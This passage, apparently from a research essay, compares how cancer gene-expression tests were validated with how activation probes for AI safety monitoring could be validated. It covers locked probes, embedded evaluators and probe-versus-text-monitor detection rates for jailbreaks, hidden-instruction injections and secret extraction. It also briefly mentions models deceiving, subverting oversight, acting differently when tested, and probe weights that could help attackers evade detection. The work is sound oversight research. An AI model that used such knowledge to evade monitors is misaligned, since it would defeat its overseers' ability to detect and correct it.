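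The NCI's 2013 checklist has more force because a funder applies it before patients receive treatment. McShane and colleagues drew up 30 criteria covering specimens, laboratory methods, the mathematical model, trial design and legal questions, and the NCI said it would use them to judge proposals for the trials it sponsors. No study seems to have measured the checklist's effect, but the Duke case offers some indirect support. The Institute of Medicine reports that NCI reviewers rejected a proposed lung cancer trial using six of the Duke tests because the descriptions did not match and nobody had validated the tests on lung tumours. Duke's committees had approved trials with similar tests, apparently trusting the journals that published them.

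A checklist for probes would be easy to write, and the table of locked settings already covers much of it. But unless someone can refuse deployment, the checklist would probably have about as little effect as REMARK. At present, the developer that wants to deploy a model usually also decides whether the probe is good enough.

### Releasing activations

Probe researchers who work with open models can share their data more fully than geneticists can. They can publish the texts, labels, code and exact model version, from which anyone with enough computing power can regenerate almost the same activations. For small studies, they can also release the activations themselves. A thousand transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, take up about 8 gigabytes for one layer and 262 gigabytes for 32 layers.

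Open data and code have already helped researchers check deception probes. An independent researcher used Apollo's released scores to confirm its nine published AUROC values, and Cooney and colleagues found the error in Apollo's threshold by reading the released code. Recalculating the AUROC values could not have revealed that error, so researchers needed the code as well as the scores.

If a model is closed, outsiders cannot regenerate any of the data. The developer may also have good reasons to withhold activations and probe weights. Activations can reveal private text, and probe weights could help someone train a model or write prompts to evade the probe. Geneticists face a similar conflict between sharing data and protecting patients' privacy. The Institute of Medicine recommends independently managed databases such as dbGaP, which gives approved researchers access to sensitive data.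 An equivalent for probes would give a few outsiders access to everything and publish the locked probe's hash, the number of examples and the results, but the public would still have to trust those outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers began admitting such outsiders in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would get employee-like access. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the agreement, adds that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

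With this access, METR should be able to make checks that no reader of a paper can. It could rerun a probe, trace its labels back to the original transcripts, check the file history for the last change to the threshold, and count how many probes the team tried. Publishing the details may be harder, because the redactable categories include information about model architecture, which arguably includes a probe's layer and the length of its activations. METR might then confirm that a probe was locked without being able to publish those details.

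OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own oversight. One of the team's four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, which comes close to asking whether a monitor would work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training. The review could uncover bad labels or selective reporting, but it might not cover a probe that monitors deployed models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,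 welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

The outside review at Duke shows that reviewers with access to data can still miss serious problems. In late 2009 the university asked two statisticians to examine the tests and meant to give them all the data and software. While they worked, Baggerly found that every validation sample in newly posted data was mislabelled and sent Duke a report. Duke's leaders withheld it from the reviewers for fear of biasing them. The reviewers also wrongly believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed test, and said they agreed with Nevins and Potti on this. They could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results, yet they judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and the trials resumed.

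Some of the new terms address these weaknesses. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it did not see. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. A locked probe can be tested this way, because the developer can claim a certain recall at a certain false positive rate on a named model version. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. That would suit probes better than a single visit, since each model update can invalidate the last result.

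Financial conflicts of interest remain a problem. Some of the Duke investigators held patents on the tests or had financial ties to companies set up to sell them, and a member of the board monitoring the trials had worked with the investigators on related research. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no common standards for such evaluations yet. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stresses in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

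Embedded evaluators could make the test repeatable by keeping the sealed package. They would bring the texts and labels, run the developer's locked probe on the real model inside the company, and leave with the scores. The company would not have to release activations or weights, and its probe builders would never see the labels. The evaluators would need permission to keep their test material secret from the company and to publish the result even if the probe fails.

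## Prospective trials and added value over cheaper tests

A locked classifier can pass a sealed test on new samples and still be useless to doctors, because its results may add nothing to what they already know or have no bearing on treatment. Biomarker researchers therefore distinguish three kinds of evidence, which Matsui defines. Analytical validity means the measurement is accurate and repeatable. Clinical validity means the score predicts the outcome. Clinical utility means patients do better when doctors use the score than when they don't.

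Khatri's repeated runs tested something like the analytical validity of probes, and an AUROC on new data is evidence of something like clinical validity. Probe research has mostly gone no further. Google uses probes on real traffic, but Kramár and colleagues report error rates on test sets, not what changed after deployment. In breast cancer, by contrast, researchers tested the clinical utility of two expression signatures in large trials.

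### The 70-gene signature and MINDACT

van 't Veer, Dai and colleagues (2002) started with 98 tumours and developed their signature from the 78 that came from women without inherited BRCA mutations. They measured about 25,000 genes, according to Genome Biology's *Breast cancer prognosis* (2002), and kept 70. Their first error estimates were too low, and the signature raised more false alarms in later groups of patients, but it continued to predict who would relapse.

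Predicting survival better than chance was not enough to make a gene-expression signature useful. Doctors already know a patient's age, the tumour's size and grade (how abnormal its cells look under a microscope), and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. A signature that only repeats this information adds cost without benefit, and comparing it with chance cannot reveal the duplication. This was a real risk in breast cancer, because much of the link between gene expression and survival reflects cell division, and pathologists already count dividing cells when they grade a tumour.

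*Validation and clinical utility of a 70-gene prognostic signature* (Buyse, Loi and colleagues, 2006) made the right comparison by testing the signature against clinical risk criteria in 307 women from five European centres. Among women with a high-risk signature, 69% were alive after ten years, whether their clinical risk was low or high. Among those with a low-risk signature, 88% of women at low clinical risk and 89% of those at high clinical risk were alive. So the signature distinguished between women with the same clinical risk, but clinical risk added little once the signature result was known.

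The MINDACT trial then tested whether doctors could use the signature to decide who needs chemotherapy. Between 2007 and 2011 it enrolled 6,693 women at 112 hospitals in nine European countries and rated each woman's risk twice, once from clinical facts and once from the 70 genes. Women had chemotherapy if both ratings were high and went without it if both were low. When the ratings disagreed, the trial randomly assigned which one to follow, so it randomised only the patients whose treatment the signature could change.

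The main question concerned women with high clinical but low genomic risk who did not receive chemotherapy. The researchers had decided in advance that the signature would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the share of these women who were alive without distant metastases after five years lay entirely above 92%. In the first results, from 2016, the share was 94.7%, with an interval from 92.5% to 96.2%.

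Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues (2021), in *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*, reported results after a median follow-up of 8.7 years. The five-year figure held up, at 95.1%, but the advantage of chemotherapy in this group had grown from 1.5 percentage points at five years to 2.6 at eight. Doctors would have to treat about 38 such women to spare one metastasis or death within eight years. Chemotherapy also does harm. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* puts the risks of severe heart problems and acute leukaemia at about 0.5% each.

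The advantage of chemotherapy may depend on age. Among women with the most common type of tumour, it was 5.0 percentage points for those aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points for older women. The estimate for the younger women is uncertain, with an interval from −0.5 to 10.4, and chemotherapy may have helped them mainly by suppressing ovarian function.

MINDACT supports a fairly narrow use of the signature. According to *Beyond Chemotherapies*, about 46% of women at high clinical risk might be able to skip chemotherapy. But chemotherapy brought no clear gain in women with low clinical and high genomic risk, so the trial gave doctors no reason to add treatment because of a high-risk result. *The Role of Nodes and Nodal Assessment in Diagnosis, Treatment and Prediction* reports that NICE, the UK's health technology assessor, did not recommend the signature because it was not cost-effective.

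### The 21-gene score, TAILORx and OPTIMA

The 21-gene recurrence score combines 16 cancer-related genes with five reference genes and runs from 0 to 100. Stored samples from older trials had suggested that it predicts who benefits from chemotherapy, not only who relapses. *The Prognostic and Predictive Value of Genomic Assays* reports that chemotherapy lowered the ten-year rate of distant recurrence by 27.6 percentage points in women who scored 31 or more and by 1.1 points in those who scored below 18. Most women have intermediate scores.

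The TAILORx trial studied that middle group. It enrolled 10,273 women with hormone-sensitive breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018, *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer*). Women who scored 10 or less had hormone therapy alone, and women who scored 26 or more also had chemotherapy. The trial randomised the 6,711 women who scored 11 to 25 between the same two treatments.

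The trial aimed to show that leaving out chemotherapy does no serious harm. The researchers decided in advance that a rate of recurrence, new cancer or death about 32% higher without chemotherapy would be unacceptable. The observed rate was 8% higher, with a confidence interval from 6% lower to 24% higher. However, 18.4% of the women assigned to chemotherapy did not have it, which makes the two groups more alike and could hide a benefit. The researchers had enlarged the trial to compensate. When they compared women by the treatment they actually had, the rate was 14% higher without chemotherapy, and the top of the interval was 31%, just below the limit.

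As in MINDACT, some younger women seemed to benefit, in this case those aged 50 or under who scored 16 to 25. ECOG-ACRIN (2022), the research group that ran the trial, reported that the main conclusions were unchanged after 12 years, although more cancers had returned after the fifth year than before it.

OPTIMA, the newest trial, used the most direct design, comparing two policies for treating everyone. It randomised 4,429 patients either to standard treatment, which included chemotherapy, or to treatment guided by Prosigna, a 50-gene test. The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026) reports that after five years 91.8% of the standard group and 90.3% of the test-guided group were free of invasive breast cancer. The University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* says the researchers, after consulting patients and doctors, had set three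 percentage points as the largest acceptable difference. The median follow-up was four years, which is short for a cancer that often returns late.

| Trial and patients compared | Outcome | With chemotherapy | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINDACT: 1,497 with high clinical and low genomic risk | Alive without distant metastases at 8 years | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| TAILORx: 6,711 with a middling score | Alive without recurrence or new cancer at 9 years | 84.3% | 83.3% |
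| The same women | No distant recurrence at 9 years | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| OPTIMA: about 3,000 with a low score | Free of invasive breast cancer at 5 years | 94.8% | 93.6% |

Even a signature with this record must continue to outperform the alternatives. AACR's *A Multimodal AI Model May Improve Recurrence Risk Stratification* (2025) reports a December 2025 comparison of the 21-gene score with an AI model that combines microscope images, clinical data and a larger set of genes. In 1,621 held-out TAILORx patients, the model ranked pairs of patients correctly by risk 73.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the 21-gene score. For distant recurrences after the fifth year, the 21-gene score was correct 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The new model forecasts recurrence better, but for now it is less proven as a guide to treatment because the study could not test whether it predicts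 who benefits from chemotherapy.

### When a second test adds something

For activation probes, the baseline that corresponds to age, stage and grade for gene-expression classifiers is a monitor that reads only the text. The developer already has the text, and a language model can read it without access to activations.

How much a probe adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the text monitor. Suppose both give scores that follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous cases score higher than harmless ones by d₁ on the text monitor and by d₂ on the probe. Let r be the correlation between the two scores among cases of the same class. The best weighted sum of the two scores then has

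AUROC = Φ(D/√2), where D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a text monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 (d₁ = 1.81) and a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 (d₂ = 1.47). Their combination reaches 0.95 if r = 0, but only 0.91 if r = 0.5. At r = 0.81 it stays at 0.90, so the probe adds nothing, even though it is far better than chance on its own.

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) proposes judging deception probes by this kind of gain. It compares monitors given a probe's output for every token with monitors that aren't, and describes the improvement from existing probes as "weak but encouraging", a much more modest verdict than an AUROC of 0.96 or more would suggest.

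A probe's gain over a text monitor also depends on how much the text reveals. Hollinsworth and colleagues' two models gave structurally identical denials of a hidden goal, one true and one false, so a text monitor would have had little evidence to use, and almost all of the probe's accuracy was added value. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a language model did better than the probes because it could read the trained models' written reasoning.

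### Probes and text detectors at equal false positive rates

Fomin compared a Llama 3.1 8B probe with three text detectors: PromptGuard 2 (a small text classifier), LlamaGuard (a language model trained as a safety filter), and Llama 3.1 8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. Detectors are hard to compare if one raises many more false alarms, so Fomin set the probe's threshold to match each text detector's false positive rate in turn. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks caught by the text detector, then by the probe. The probe had not been trained on the dataset being tested.

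| Text detector and shared false positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Instructions hidden in emails and similar material | Attacks through tools | Attempts to extract secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 0.4% | 36.7 / 45.8 | 48.5 / 20.4 | 37.3 / 20.5 | – / 24.3 | 100.0 / 11.5 |
| LlamaGuard, 3.0% | 97.4 / 63.9 | 28.9 / 55.6 | 27.4 / 60.4 | – / 87.9 | 15.2 / 54.1 |
| Llama as judge, 4.4% | 85.8 / 67.0 | 60.0 / 62.7 | 7.1 / 64.9 | 21.5 / 94.5 | 31.8 / 63.4 |

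The dashes mark attacks that a detector cannot process because its input format cannot include tool output. The probe is clearly better than LlamaGuard and the judge at detecting hidden instructions, but clearly worse at detecting plainly harmful requests. At the strictest setting, which matters most when attacks are rare, the probe performs worse than PromptGuard 2 on three of the four kinds of attack that both can process.

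These results don't show how much using activations helped, because the probe was trained on 16 other datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, whereas Fomin used the text detectors as supplied. A text classifier trained on the same 16 datasets would have been a fairer comparison.

The judge's performance also depended on its instructions. On a set of hidden-instruction attacks and harmless prompts, the judge caught 11.0% of the attacks with a plain instruction. Adding three worked examples raised this to 46.0%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. Telling the judge that it was a security analyst raised it to 93.0%, but the judge then flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts. The probe caught 68.2% with a false positive rate of 3.4%, so it still beat the best instruction with a usable false positive rate, though by much less than in the table. A stronger judge than an 8-billion-parameter model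 might have closed the rest of the gap.

Matching false positive rates slightly favors the probe, because Fomin set the thresholds using the harmless prompts in the test, which a developer cannot do with new traffic. The best threshold for the probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

### When low cost is the point

Kramár and colleagues compared their cyberattack probes with much more powerful language models. Because attacks are very rare, their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, the selected probe 2.64% and the smaller Flash-Lite 3.71%. Although its error was higher than Flash's, the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

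When Flash read only the prompts on which the probe was unsure, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone, even at about one fiftieth of the cost. At that cost Flash can read only about one prompt in 50, so this is presumably a different setting from the one in which it read 8%. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is doubtful because the error bars are wide and the comparison comes from test results at many different thresholds.

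Using the probe together with Flash could plausibly improve accuracy, because they make different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. It missed 42.5% of attacks disguised as part of a story, compared with 20.7% for Flash.

Low cost can justify a probe even if it adds no accuracy. Suppose a developer can afford to have a language model read 2% of its traffic, and the model detects 90% of the dangerous cases it reads. If the developer picks the 2% at random, the model will catch 1.8% of all dangerous cases. If a probe picks the 2% and 80% of the dangerous cases are among them, the model will catch 72%. Having the model read everything would catch 90% but cost fifty times as much.

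A probe in this role has to beat other cheap filters, such as a small text classifier, at the same total cost. The probe's cost should include retraining and revalidating it whenever the model changes, which a text classifier may not need.

### What a prospective probe trial might look like

The designs of the breast cancer trials can be adapted to test activation probes. The developer would first lock the probe and the plan for analysing the results. The probe would then score live traffic without anyone acting on its alarms, while existing safeguards stayed in place. If an alarm led the system to block a request, the user might rewrite it, and nobody could tell how the probe would have scored the conversation otherwise.

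Reviewers would receive the cases that the probe flagged, the cases that the text monitor flagged and a random sample of the rest. The cases would be mixed together and shown without scores, because reviewers would probably judge a case more harshly if they knew the probe had flagged it. They would still act on any danger they confirmed. The probe's added value is the dangerous cases it flagged that the text monitor missed, but its drawbacks include the harmless cases that only it flagged.

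A second stage would measure the effect on decisions. Following OPTIMA, the developer could randomly choose which accounts or projects have their probe alarms sent to the safety team. It could then compare how many dangerous cases the team stopped in each group, how quickly the team acted and how much harmless work it interrupted. The developer should also record what the team did with each alarm. If the team ignores many of them, a good probe will look useless, just as women who declined their assigned chemotherapy could have hidden its benefit in TAILORx.

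The developer could follow MINDACT and randomise only the cases on which the probe and the text monitor disagree. The closest parallel would be to let a low probe score cancel an expensive human review that the text monitor would otherwise have triggered. This could save a lot of work, but it treats a low score as evidence of safety, so the developer should try it only where a miss would do little damage.

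Such a trial would need a lot of traffic, because its precision depends mainly on the number of dangerous cases. TAILORx ran its final analysis only after 835 recurrences, new cancers or deaths. If one interaction in 100,000 is dangerous, a trial would need about 84 million interactions to include 835 dangerous ones. A large provider has that much traffic, but time is a harder constraint. MINDACT took nine years to produce its first results, and a model update can make a probe obsolete within months.

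### Finding the misses

Random review of unflagged cases reveals little when danger is rare. The probe in the earlier example catches 95 of the 100 dangerous cases in ten million interactions and flags about 100,000 harmless ones. Its five misses lie among 9.9 million unflagged interactions. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they have a 99.5% chance of finding no misses. If the probe had caught none of the 100, they would still have a 90% chance of finding none, so they can hardly distinguish an excellent probe from a useless one this way.

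If a review of 10,000 unflagged interactions finds no dangerous ones, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in 10,000 unflagged interactions are dangerous, or 3,000 in total. Since the probe flagged 95 dangerous interactions, we can conclude only that its recall is above 3%.

Reviewers can do better by reading more of the cases that look most likely to be misses, such as those just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for this. If they read a tenth of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases and find three dangerous ones, they can estimate that there are about 30 among the 100,000. This does not help with dangerous cases that every monitor scores low.

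Cancer researchers have an advantage over probe researchers because a relapse usually becomes apparent. Doctors in TAILORx could wait and see which low-scoring women relapsed. Some attacks that a probe misses are also discovered later, for example when a victim reports a break-in, but a successful deception may never be discovered.

Evaluators can partly make up for this by planting dangerous cases whose labels they know. Suppose they hide 300 requests for help with cyberattacks in the traffic. The probe flags 285, and reviewers who don't know which cases are planted confirm 257 of those, so the whole process catches about 86% of the planted requests. If reviewers also confirm 86 real requests over the same period, the evaluators can estimate that there were about 100 real ones. That estimate assumes real requests are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the process catches real requests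 only half as often, there were about 200.

Planted cases can therefore replace random review for measuring recall on kinds of danger that evaluators can imitate. They also test whether an alarm reaches someone who acts on it. But they cannot show how often real danger occurs or reveal forms of it that nobody has thought of, and real attackers change their methods after the system blocks them. To plant cases of deception, evaluators would first have to induce it, which again raises the doubt about whether the model is really deceiving anyone. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use.
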